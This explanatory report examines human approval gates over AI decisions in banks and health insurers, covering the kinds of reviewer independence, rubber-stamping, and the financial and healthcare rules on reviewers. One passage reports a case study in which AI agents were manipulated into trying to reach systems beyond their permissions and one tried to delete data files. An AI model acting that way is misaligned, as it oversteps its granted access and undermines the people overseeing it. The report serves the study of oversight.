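# Independent human review of AI decisions in finance and healthcare: who verifies the reviewers, and how their independence is audited

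## What an approval gate is and what makes its reviewer independent

An approval gate is a point in a process where software holds an AI system's proposed action until an authorised reviewer, the approver, approves or rejects it. The approver is usually a person but can be another AI system. Banks, insurers and hospitals use these gates for actions where mistakes are serious, such as moving money or refusing care. A gate protects people only if the approver would sometimes reject an action, and for good reasons; an approver who approves everything only delays the actions and puts a name on record.

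Engineers build the approval gate into the software around an AI model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers construct agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It describes three common arrangements. Under pre-execution approval, the agent pauses before every potentially consequential action and waits for a person to confirm it. Under post-execution review, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work goes further. With escalation triggers, the agent runs alone until a sign of risk, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence, makes it stop and ask. Post-execution review works as a gate only where someone can still undo the action, and a bank often cannot recall a payment it has sent.

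Zhou and colleagues describe an agent's autonomy as a configurable parameter, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. Somebody has to choose the setting. If a bank sends its approvers only payments above $1 million, the person who set that threshold has approved every smaller payment in advance.

### Two proposals and the layers above them

A company asks its bank to send $2 million to a supplier it has never paid before. The bank's AI agent compares the order with the invoice, the company's payment history and the fraud screening results, and proposes releasing the money. The bank holds the payment until a payments officer approves it. If the agent has missed a forged invoice, the officer is the last person who can stop the transfer.

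A hospital doctor asks a health insurer to cover three weeks of inpatient rehabilitation for a stroke patient. The insurer's AI system compares the request and the patient's records with the coverage criteria, a kind of assessment US insurers call utilization review, and recommends refusing the stay as not medically necessary. The refusal takes effect only when a physician on the insurer's staff signs it.

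Both examples are invented, but similar gates appear in a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), mentions human approval for transactions above a certain value and for health insurance claims. The FSB's final guidance calls for clear, risk-based triggers for seeking approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

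The two cases differ in whom a mistake harms. A wrong release costs the customer or the bank money, and somebody will usually notice the loss. A wrong refusal harms the patient but saves the insurer the price of the stay, at least at first, and it may go unnoticed unless the patient appeals.

Several further layers stand above each approver.

| Layer | Payment | Treatment | What the layer examines |
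|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Payment agent | Coverage-review system | The payment order or the treatment request |
| Approver | Payments officer | Insurer's physician | One proposal and the evidence behind it |
| Overseeing team | Operational-risk team | Clinical quality team | The approver's decisions taken together: speed, errors, and the share of AI proposals rejected or changed (the override rate) |
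| Internal audit | Bank's audit department | Insurer's audit department | Whether the approver and the overseeing team both do their jobs |
| Outside reviewer | External auditor | Accreditor | Whether the firm's controls meet an outside standard |
| Public supervisor | Banking supervisor | Insurance regulator | Whether the firm obeys the law and has working controls |

Each layer further down the table deals less with the case and more with records of it. The payments officer can open the invoice and telephone the customer. An internal auditor who arrives months later mostly has a log. That log may cover the agent's work in detail. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that record every model call, tool use and branch in a decision. The record of the human review may be only a user name and a time, which would be the same whether the reviewer read the case carefully or clicked by reflex. Design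 Pty, a company that responded to the FSB's consultation, named this as a gap in the draft, which relies on people's approval but does not explain how a firm should produce, document and later check that approval.

Auditors use the term "three lines" for the division of duties within a firm among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal audit, which examines both. The Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update* summarises the older version as management control, risk and control monitoring, and independent assurance through internal audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, revised the model in 2020. The revision gave managers the first-line and second-line roles, kept internal audit as the third line, put a board or other governing body over all of them, and addressed the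 position of outside assurance providers (IIA, 2020). The third line's independence depends largely on whom it reports to. According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), a guide from the profession's British and Irish body, internal audit reports directly to the governing body. Its findings therefore need not pass through the managers it has examined.

The Chartered IIA's *New lines* stresses that the lines are roles rather than departments, and one person or team may hold a mix of them. A risk manager who helped write the payments officers' checklist and now monitors how well it works has a role in two lines. The approver normally belongs to the first line, because approving payments is part of running a payments business. A bank can therefore follow the three lines and still have an approver who answers to the head of payments.

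A narrower safeguard at the gate is segregation of duties, the rule that no one person or account can both initiate and approve the same action. In a bank without AI, one clerk enters a payment and a different clerk releases it. Agents complicate the rule because they can have their own accounts. If an officer tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves its proposal, the log lists two accounts, but one person has done both jobs. A similar problem arises if one engineer controls both the agent that proposes payments and a second AI system that approves them. Even when a firm does keep the duties apart, it ensures little more than that a second person is involved. That person may still share a boss with the first, earn a bonus for speed, or approve payments without reading anything.

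### Four kinds of independence

Those gaps correspond to different meanings of "independent" reviewer. Four of them are worth separating, since an approver can be independent in one sense but not in another.

**Organisational independence** means that the approver does not report to the people whose work is under review. When the work comes from an AI system, those people are the team that runs the system and the business unit that relies on its output. For example, a payments officer would need to work in a separate control department rather than under the head of payments.

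**Financial independence** means that the approver's pay, fees and future work do not depend on the outcome of the review. Suppose the insurer sends its proposed refusals to an outside firm of physicians. The physicians have organisational independence because nobody at the insurer manages them, but they lack financial independence if the insurer can move the contract to a firm that overturns fewer refusals. The payments officer may have a fixed salary but report to a boss who wants payments to go out, which gives the officer some financial independence but no organisational independence. The financial independence is only partial because the boss probably has a say in promotions. Pay can also depend on outcomes indirectly. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification, a flat fee per case rewards approval even though no contract mentions outcomes.

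**Informational independence** means the approver forms a judgement from the underlying evidence before seeing the AI system's answer, or without seeing it at all. This is usually meant to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. A physician under no managerial or financial pressure still lacks informational independence if the case opens on a screen with a drafted refusal letter.

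Hiding the letter may not be enough. If the AI system also chose which pages of the patient's record to display, the physician is judging only what the system selected. Many designs would let the system grant requests by itself and send only proposed refusals to a physician, who then knows the system's conclusion before opening the file. To prevent that, the insurer would have to mix in some requests that the system proposed to grant. The payments officer likewise knows the system's conclusion if only proposals to release reach the gate.

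**Error independence** means that the approver's mistakes are statistically unrelated to the mistakes of the system under review. Knowing that the agent got a particular payment wrong should not help anyone predict whether the officer got it wrong too. The more their mistakes overlap, the less the second check adds.

This kind of independence can be missing even when the other three are in place. For example, a fraudster changes the supplier's telephone number in the bank's files. The agent checks the order against those files and finds nothing wrong. The officer works in a separate department on a fixed salary and has not seen the agent's recommendation. The officer calls the number on file, reaches the fraudster, and approves the payment. Both checks failed because they relied on the same files. In the insurer's case, the shared source might be an outdated coverage criterion or a hospital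 record that omits the patient's recent fall at home. If the approver is a second AI system, the shared source could be training data.

Conversely, an officer who reports to the head of payments and has read the agent's recommendation is less independent on paper, but may still look up the supplier's number elsewhere and catch a fraud that the agent had no way to detect.

Error independence must also be established differently from the other kinds. An auditor can check reporting lines on an organisation chart, payment terms in a contract, and the order in which facts appear on a screen. But the auditor needs many decided cases, and a reliable record of which decisions were wrong, to tell whether two sets of mistakes coincide.

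A reviewer can meet any of the four definitions of independence without being competent. An approver who tossed a coin could meet the organisational, financial and error definitions, but would still let through half of the wrong proposals. One who read the evidence first and misunderstood it would meet the informational definition. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about change.

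### Approving an action and approving a model

The payments officer decides whether to approve one transfer. Months earlier, at another gate, somebody else at the bank decided that the agent was fit to propose transfers at all. Typically, a team tests the system on past payments, writes up its weaknesses, and recommends that a committee allow it into use.

A committee approves a model based on its performance across many cases. Suppose the agent made the right proposal for 99 of every 100 test payments, and the committee accepted that. If the agent then proposes 2,000 large releases a month and performs as well as in testing, about 20 of them will be wrong. The committee knew there would be errors but could not know which payments would be wrong, so the officer has to find them. The officer, however, sees payments one at a time and is badly placed to notice a pattern. Similarly, an insurer's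 physician could judge every file on its merits and never learn that the system proposes refusal more often for patients from one region. Testing the model could reveal this pattern.

Each gate has its own approver, and independence at one does not carry over to the other. The most important separation at the model gate is between the people who built or bought the system and those who test it, while at the action gate it is between the payments business and the officer who approves payments. A bank might have excellent, well-protected model testers and a payments officer who quickly approves everything. That bank could still be fully compliant, because rules often cover only the approval of models.

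A middle course is for a person to approve limits in advance. The bank might let the agent release payments below a set amount to suppliers the customer has paid before, and require an officer's approval only for the rest. The volume of decisions pushes firms towards this approach. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's draft recommendations on oversight as shaped by what human review can achieve at scale. Setting limits resembles approving a model more than approving an action, because the person who sets them never sees the individual payment. A firm may call both arrangements "human oversight", so an outsider needs to ask which one it means.

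### Where the chain of checkers ends

If an approver can be dependent, careless or wrong in the same way as the machine, someone has to check the approver. That checker can have the same faults and needs checking too, but no institution can keep adding checkers forever. The four kinds of independence apply to every checker in the table. The external auditor has no boss inside the bank, but the bank pays the audit fee. An accreditor likewise depends on fees from the insurers and hospitals that seek its approval. A supervisor takes no fee for a favourable verdict, but may rely on the bank's own reports for most of what it knows, which weakens its informational independence.

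In both examples the chain of checks ends, at least formally, with the public supervisor, which answers to legislators, courts and state audit offices rather than to another supervisor. Ending there is tolerable if the auditors and the supervisor can find faults in the earlier checks without redoing all the work, for instance by sampling. Evidence from outside the chain also helps. When a defrauded customer complains, the complaint reaches people who had no part in approving the payment. The insurer gets less of this evidence, since a patient who has been refused rehabilitation may go home without complaining, so its chain depends more on someone deliberately re-examining the decision.

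A long chain therefore does not prove that anyone has looked. Three questions remain to be answered with evidence. Who is responsible for verifying that the payments officer and the insurer's physician are independent, and in which of the four senses? Which tests would distinguish a real examination from rubber-stamping, that is, approving without an examination that could have led to rejection? And do those tests, and the reviews they are meant to protect, reduce the number of wrong payments and wrong refusals that get through?

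## What financial rules require of reviewers and who enforces it

Financial regulators have written in much more detail about the people who test a bank's models than about the people who approve what a model proposes. Since April 2026, the main US text on the subject has excluded the kind of AI agent that would propose a payment. International guidance covers that agent and the person who approves its proposals, but no bank has to follow it. EU law requires lenders that use AI to assess consumers to have reviewers with the competence and authority to overrule the AI, but doesn't require those reviewers to work outside the lending business.

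### US guidance on testing models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer when it bases decisions on a model's output. Bankers call it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), withdraws the general guidance of April 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

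The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of SR 11-7, effective challenge, and applies it from a model's development to its monitoring in use. Challengers need expertise, standing and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". The regulators let each bank decide how much independence is sufficient. They add that the quality of validation, which tests whether a model works as expected and where it fails, depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function.

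The regulators were more explicit in 2011. They wrote in SR 11-7 that the people who validate a model should generally not build it, use it or have a stake in whether it passes. They also tied good incentives to separation from the developers and to well-designed pay practices, so the guidance covered both organisational and financial independence. The 2026 text mentions incentives only once, as an example of a conflict of interest between development and validation groups, and does not mention pay.

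The change on reporting lines is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 also warned against treating a separate reporting line as proof of independence and asked banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. An objective reviewer who sits near the developers may well find more problems than a distant one who understands little. But an examiner can check a reporting line in a few minutes, whereas they have to redo part of a validation to judge whether it was rigorous.

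The more important loss concerns who checks the validators. SR 11-7 asked internal audit to evaluate the main validators' objectivity, competence and standing, and whether they had the right incentives to find and report problems. Few regulatory texts come as close to naming someone who must verify a reviewer's independence. Under SR 26-2, internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow its policies, and only where the bank includes internal audit in its model risk management. Auditors can still ask about the validators' incentives, but regulators no longer request it. It is unclear how much the old wording achieved. In 2012, a year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades whose risk model its own reviewers had approved.

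SR 26-2 also has little force, because the regulators state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank's validators answer to its developers presumably cannot object to that arrangement alone, and would have to connect it to something unlawful or unsafe.

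The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank can usually rely on its ordinary internal controls, unless it has unusually many or complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Even a large bank may start using a model before it has been validated if the business need is urgent, as long as the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls, such as limits on its use.

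For AI agents, the most important part of the guidance is its definition of a model. The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates, including some AI, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". In the example of the $2 million payment, the guidance probably covers the statistical score that screens for fraud, but it does not cover the agent that reads the score and proposes releasing the money. A footnote leaves the controls on generative and agentic AI to the bank's own risk management.

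The guidance has a similar gap on error independence. The regulators ask banks to consider the combined risk from several models, including their reliance on the same assumptions, data or methods. If two models in scope both used the supplier file that a fraudster had altered, a bank following the guidance should notice their shared reliance on it. But the bank would not have to consider whether the agent and the payments officer who phones the number in that file are likely to fail together, because the officer is not a model.

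In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies announced that they would request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The bulletin also withdrew the model risk booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, which had informed examiners' understanding of the subject for years. Until something replaces it, an OCC examiner assessing an AI agent has general safety principles to work from but no model guidance that covers the agent.

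### International guidance on approvers

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft of June 2026 covers what happens at an approval gate in much more detail. The FSB treats oversight as meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". To counter automation bias, it suggests performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. A bank that adopted this would appraise its payments officer on wrong payments caught and sound payments released, not only on how many the officer cleared in an hour.

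Under the draft's one provision on independence, firms should assign monitoring of a deployed AI system to staff who took no part in designing or developing it, to promote objectivity. Those staff could still report to the business that profits from the system. For example, a risk team that reports to the head of payments would satisfy the provision.

For agents that handle money, the FSB's suggestions include human approval or dual authorisation of transactions above a certain value, no direct access for agents to payment systems, and an audit trail of what each agent did. Dual authorisation normally means that two people must approve. This protects against one corrupt or careless officer, but much less against the altered telephone number, because the draft doesn't require the two officers to work from different evidence, and both might call the fraudster. The FSB comes closest to addressing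 error independence in its advice on testing AI systems, where it notes that comparing a system with an alternative helps most when the alternative uses different data or methods.

Under the draft, firms should also analyse patterns of human oversight. They should investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without change, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping, and overrides that suggest a pervasive fault in the agent.

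An officer's record of approvals is weak evidence until it covers many proposals. Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposals are wrong and that the errors fall at random. An officer who approves all 50 proposals reviewed in a month may have examined each with care, since the chance that all 50 were right is about 60%. If the officer approves 500 in a row, the chance that all were right is below 1%, and the bank has good reason to investigate. Banks most want officers to examine rare, large transactions, but there may never be enough of these for the approval rate to reveal much. The FSB leaves the design of better tests to firms and their auditors.

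The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents in its final guidance, published in October 2026. Reuters reported that the final version calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, along with the risk-based triggers for approval. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It instead advises firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

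This deletion matters for segregation of duties. If an agent counted as an employee, a bank could argue that a payment initiated by the agent and approved by an officer had involved two members of staff. The argument would be weak even then, since the officer might have given the agent its instructions, but the draft's wording gave it some support. Personnel controls also rely on deterrents such as the prospect of dismissal, which probably would not restrain software.

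DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study, included in the final report, of testing at a large life insurer. People could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An agent that can reach other systems might reach the system that records approvals, so the bank has to place the approval gate where the agent cannot alter it.

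The FSB describes its 12 practices as a voluntary and flexible framework that firms adapt to their size and to the risks of each use. The FSB has no power to make rules for individual banks and does not inspect them. The draft practices include assessing whether human overseers are effective, but firms make that assessment themselves. A national supervisor could write the practices into its own expectations, which would give someone outside the bank a reason to check whether the bank follows them.

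### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK approach resembles the American one of 2011. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles for model risk management, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. Under one of the five principles, banks should have a validation function that provides ongoing, independent and effective challenge to the development and use of models. The PRA also expects a bank to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework and to have internal audit periodically assess how well the framework works.

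SS1/23 applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Unlike the American definition of a model, which covers only quantitative estimates, its definition includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that drafts a recommendation. SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules, but a PRA supervisor can press a bank to meet them, and can use binding rules on risk control if the bank's failings are serious.

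The PRA has been asking firms how they apply these principles to AI. QA Financial, a trade publication, reported that chief risk officers and senior model risk staff from 21 regulated firms met supervisors in October 2025 and discussed governance, validation, explainability and oversight of AI bought from other companies. These subjects all concern how firms approve models rather than how they approve individual payments.

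The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes individual senior managers answerable for the areas they run. A manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach can face personal sanctions, so the head of payments has a reason to care whether reviewers actually assess the payments they approve. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that the regime is not a complete answer for AI, because many newer tools can make decisions autonomously and some firms use them to replace human judgement altogether. This makes it harder to decide what counts as a reasonable step. A manager could cite the fact that a person had to approve each payment, and it would be unfortunate if that counted in the manager's favour without anyone checking whether the approver had ever rejected one.

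The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions in November 2025. They cover the board's responsibilities, an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each use matters, and controls that include human oversight and testing. In a December 2024 paper, the Authority reported that banks typically sent higher-risk AI to independent validators and accepted review by peers for the rest. Guidelines in Singapore carry no penalties of their own, but the Authority considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's overall risk.

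### EU law on credit decisions

The EU has gone further than these jurisdictions in requiring human review of AI by law, although only for certain uses. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, but not systems that detect financial fraud or assess the credit of companies. An agent that proposes supplier payments would therefore normally not be subject to the review requirement.

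Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

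These requirements enable a reviewer to reject the system's answer, but they do not make the reviewer independent of the lender's sales targets. They also allow the reviewer to see the score before forming a judgment, since Article 14 relies on awareness of automation bias rather than on withholding the output. The Act's stricter rule, that at least two people must separately verify a result before anyone acts on it, applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database, but not to credit.

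Verification under the Act is mostly internal at first. A provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the design. A bank must monitor the system in use, but it meets this duty by following the internal governance rules in existing financial law. National financial supervisors enforce these parts of the Act for the institutions they already supervise. Breaches of either article can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher figure applying to large firms.

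In 2026, EU legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems used for credit scoring from August of that year to 2 December 2027, which gives lenders more time to prepare.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A lender may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

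Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, lenders may be tempted to add a nominal reviewer. Guidelines written by the EU's data protection authorities and endorsed in 2018 by their joint body, the European Data Protection Board, say that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Of the texts discussed here, the guidelines most directly make rubber-stamping a legal problem, because a decision that receives only a token review still counts as automated under the law.

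The Court of Justice of the EU extended the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-reporting agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision.

The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. The judges also thought SCHUFA's view would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision.

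Under the judgment, the question is how much a person relied on the machine, not only whether a person was present. If a loan officer formally decides every application but refuses nearly everyone with a score below 600, the score may be the real decision. To show otherwise, a lender would want records of officers disagreeing with the score and their reasons. The Court did not say how often officers would need to disagree, and infrequent disagreement could also mean that the score is good.

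Unlike bank supervision, GDPR enforcement can start with a refused customer, who can complain to a data protection authority or go to court even if no auditor has noticed a fault. Fines for infringing people's rights under the regulation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the customer first has to suspect that no one examined the application, and a refusal letter rarely gives much evidence of that.

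### What supervisors asked in 2026

In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), describes meetings with national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee processes that AI increasingly handles, including repetitive work in middle and back offices. Bank executives were promoting AI as a way to reduce staff at the time, and the people they might cut include those who would oversee the AI.

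In the United States, by contrast, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking. She can pursue this as chair of the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, the role in which the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, sent her its comments on the FSB's draft (GFMA, 2026).

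Lighter oversight of low-risk uses can coexist with strict approval of high-risk ones, and the FSB's practices are proportionate in this sense. But this approach makes the classification of each use more important. If a bank is allowed to decide for itself that its payments agent is low-risk, the officer's review becomes optional before anyone has examined how well that review works. A supervisor concerned with independence would therefore want to know who classified the agent and whether that person gained from faster payments.

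Firms discussing AI with the Bank of England mostly raised practical limits. Several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems multiplied (Bank of England, 2026). Validators have tended to study how a model turns inputs into outputs, which the participants considered neither tenable nor fully effective for the most complex systems. They said that agentic AI also challenged the idea of a "human in the loop", regulators' term for a person who approves each of an AI system's decisions. Firms have an interest in lighter checks, so these statements are better evidence of what they find burdensome than of what works.

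### The dispute over human approval

Some senior regulators share the firms' doubts. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed agents that shop and trade on people's behalf in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, she considers it "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to approve everything these agents do. She pointed out that regulators had not built their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and suggested that governance and accountability might need more sophisticated arrangements.

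A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported similar views from executives at the Bank of England and the FSB, who suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. On this view, a bank should make someone accountable for the whole process, including the agent's limits, its testing and the monitoring of its results, and should not expect much from a person who checks outputs one by one.

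Arithmetic supports the doubters. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and each takes ten minutes to examine properly. The bank would need more than 200 officers working eight-hour days without a break. With only 20, it would have to accept long delays or limit each examination to about one minute. Agents that trade in fractions of a second leave no time for human approval.

One response is to have software do much of the monitoring of AI agents and alert people when something looks wrong, which the FSB's draft calls "AI-in-the-loop". The Asian Banker notes that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which their global body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions, calls "AI as a judge". This solves the problem of volume but does not ensure that the monitoring system's errors are independent of those made by the system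 it checks.

The main argument for keeping human approval is that an approver can stop a wrong payment before the money leaves. A senior manager who is accountable for the whole process has a strong reason to improve it, but learns of a wrong payment only afterwards, from reports prepared by other people or by the agents themselves. Banks that shed the staff who know how to examine a payment may also find it hard to restore the control later. The FSB lists deskilling among the risks of AI adoption.

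EU law also gives consumer lenders a reason to keep individual review. A lender that replaced it with accountability for the process would be taking solely automated decisions, so Article 22 of the GDPR would apply in full. The lender would need one of the permitted grounds, and if it relied on contract or consent, it would have to provide a human reviewer to any customer who asked. It could carry out fewer reviews, but it would still need reviewers.

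Breeden objects to having humans approve every agent action, and the FSB's risk-based triggers reserve approval for some of them. Both positions allow a bank to set limits in advance and hold only payments like the $2 million transfer for an officer. They still disagree about how much protection the officer provides once there are few enough payments to review properly. This depends on how often reviewers catch errors in practice, and neither side has offered much evidence on that.

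Reserving approval for fewer, larger cases would at least make independence more practical. A bank that sends its officers 40 payments a day instead of 10,000 can place those officers outside the payments business, pay them without regard to volume, and give them time to find a telephone number that the agent did not supply. No financial rule discussed here requires all of that, and none makes a body outside the bank responsible for routinely verifying that whoever approves an individual action is independent.

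| Duty | Responsible party | Who verifies | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge of models by sufficiently independent experts (SR 26-2) | US bank | Internal audit where the bank involves it; federal examiners to a limited extent | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance alone; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Monitoring of deployed AI by staff who did not build it (FSB draft) | Financial institution | The institution itself | Voluntary |
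| Human approval or dual authorisation of large agent transactions; investigation of rubber-stamping (FSB draft) | Financial institution | The institution itself | Voluntary |
| Independent validation of models (SS1/23) | UK bank with approved capital models, under a named senior manager | Internal audit; PRA | Supervisory expectation, backed by binding rules on risk control |
| Human oversight and testing in proportion to risk (Singapore's proposed guidelines) | Financial institution | Monetary Authority of Singapore | No direct penalty; affects the Authority's assessment of the firm |
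| Design that lets people oversee and overrule a credit-scoring system (AI Act, Article 14) | Provider | Provider's own assessment; national financial supervisor | Binding from December 2027 |
| Competent, trained reviewers with authority (AI Act, Article 26) | Lender | Lender's internal governance; national financial supervisor | Binding from December 2027 |
| Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards for solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Lender; also the scoring agency if the lender draws strongly on its score | Data protection authorities and courts, often after a complaint | Binding now |

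## What healthcare rules require of reviewers and who enforces it

US health law, unlike banking rules, usually lets patients appeal to an outside physician when an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The insurer does not employ this physician and often cannot choose them. Before that appeal, the reviewer usually works for the company that would pay for the care, and the rules mostly concern the reviewer's licence and expertise. No outside body routinely checks the independence of hospital staff who decide whether to act on an AI system's advice.

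### Who may refuse treatment

California enacted SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, while Cigna and UnitedHealth faced lawsuits over the use of software to refuse coverage. The law's central rule, as summarised in DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), is that only a licensed physician or healthcare professional may determine medical necessity. That person must be competent to evaluate the case's clinical issues and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. An AI tool may assist, but it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or rely solely on data about groups of patients.

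Insurers in California already used licensed professionals for these decisions, so the law mainly stops insurers from replacing them with software. An early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120*, would only have required a physician to supervise the use of AI tools, which would have been closer to approving a model. The final law requires a clinician to decide each refusal.

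Two state agencies enforce California's SB 1120: the Department of Managed Health Care for health plans and the Department of Insurance for other health insurers. Both can impose administrative penalties, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime. Insurers must also disclose their use of AI and open the tools to audits and compliance reviews, which Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* lists among the main changes.

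An insurer can comply with all of these rules and still have a dependent reviewer. Suppose a licensed rehabilitation specialist handles the stroke patient's request, reports to the executive in charge of medical spending, and has to finish 60 files a day. Each file opens with a refusal letter already drafted by the AI system. The physician reads the hospital doctor's recommendation and the patient's history, then signs the letter. This meets California's requirement that a competent, licensed person consider the right material and make the decision. But the physician has neither organisational nor informational independence, and an inspector who checked only licences and specialties would miss this. A rule to secure independence would have to cover reporting lines, pay and the order in which reviewers see the evidence, and someone outside the insurer would have to inspect all three.

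Under the federal rule *Internal claims and appeals and external review processes* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), most insurers and employer health plans must not hire, pay, promote or dismiss reviewers according to how likely they are to support refusals. This bars an open bonus for refusing care. It does not clearly rule out a bonus for speed, even though the quickest way to finish a file may be to sign the letter on the screen.

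If an insurer breaks the regulation's rules on internal appeals, other than in minor ways, the patient can skip the rest of the insurer's process and go straight to an outside reviewer or to court. The court then gives the insurer's judgement no special weight. But few patients know how an insurer pays its physicians, so they are unlikely to discover a breach involving that pay.

Other states have passed laws similar to California's. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making refusals, even in part, and its insurance commissioner may audit an insurer's use of such systems at any time. Maryland requires insurers to report whether AI was involved in their refusals. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, does the most to protect the reviewer's own judgement. The insurer's medical director must personally review each refusal on medical grounds and may not rely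 solely on anyone else's recommendation. However, the director still works for the insurer and can read the AI system's answer first.

These state laws leave out many patients because federal law largely displaces them for health plans that employers fund themselves and for Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the federal programme for older and disabled Americans, and about half the people on it are covered by Medicare Advantage plans, which are private.

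The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets the rules for those plans. Since 2024, plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS told plans that an algorithm would not comply if it decided coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual's circumstances. Before a plan refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or other professional with expertise appropriate to the service must review the case. The reviewer can be an employee of the plan.

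CMS requires the committee that approves each plan's review policies to include at least one practising physician with no conflict of interest involving the plan. This physician votes on the policies but doesn't see individual refusals. CMS audits the plans and can fine them, stop them from enrolling new members or end their contracts.

### Contractors that earn money from refusals

In original Medicare, where the government itself pays the bills, CMS has given some reviewers a direct financial stake in refusing care. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. In each of six states, a technology company uses AI to review requests for selected services, such as steroid injections for back pain and certain nerve stimulators. Doctors can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review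 the claim.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows software to approve prior authorization requests by itself but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. Clinicians reviewing these requests therefore lack informational independence, because they can tell that the software did not approve the requests they see. Bill review is better in this respect because a clinician examines every bill submitted for review, including those the company goes on to approve.

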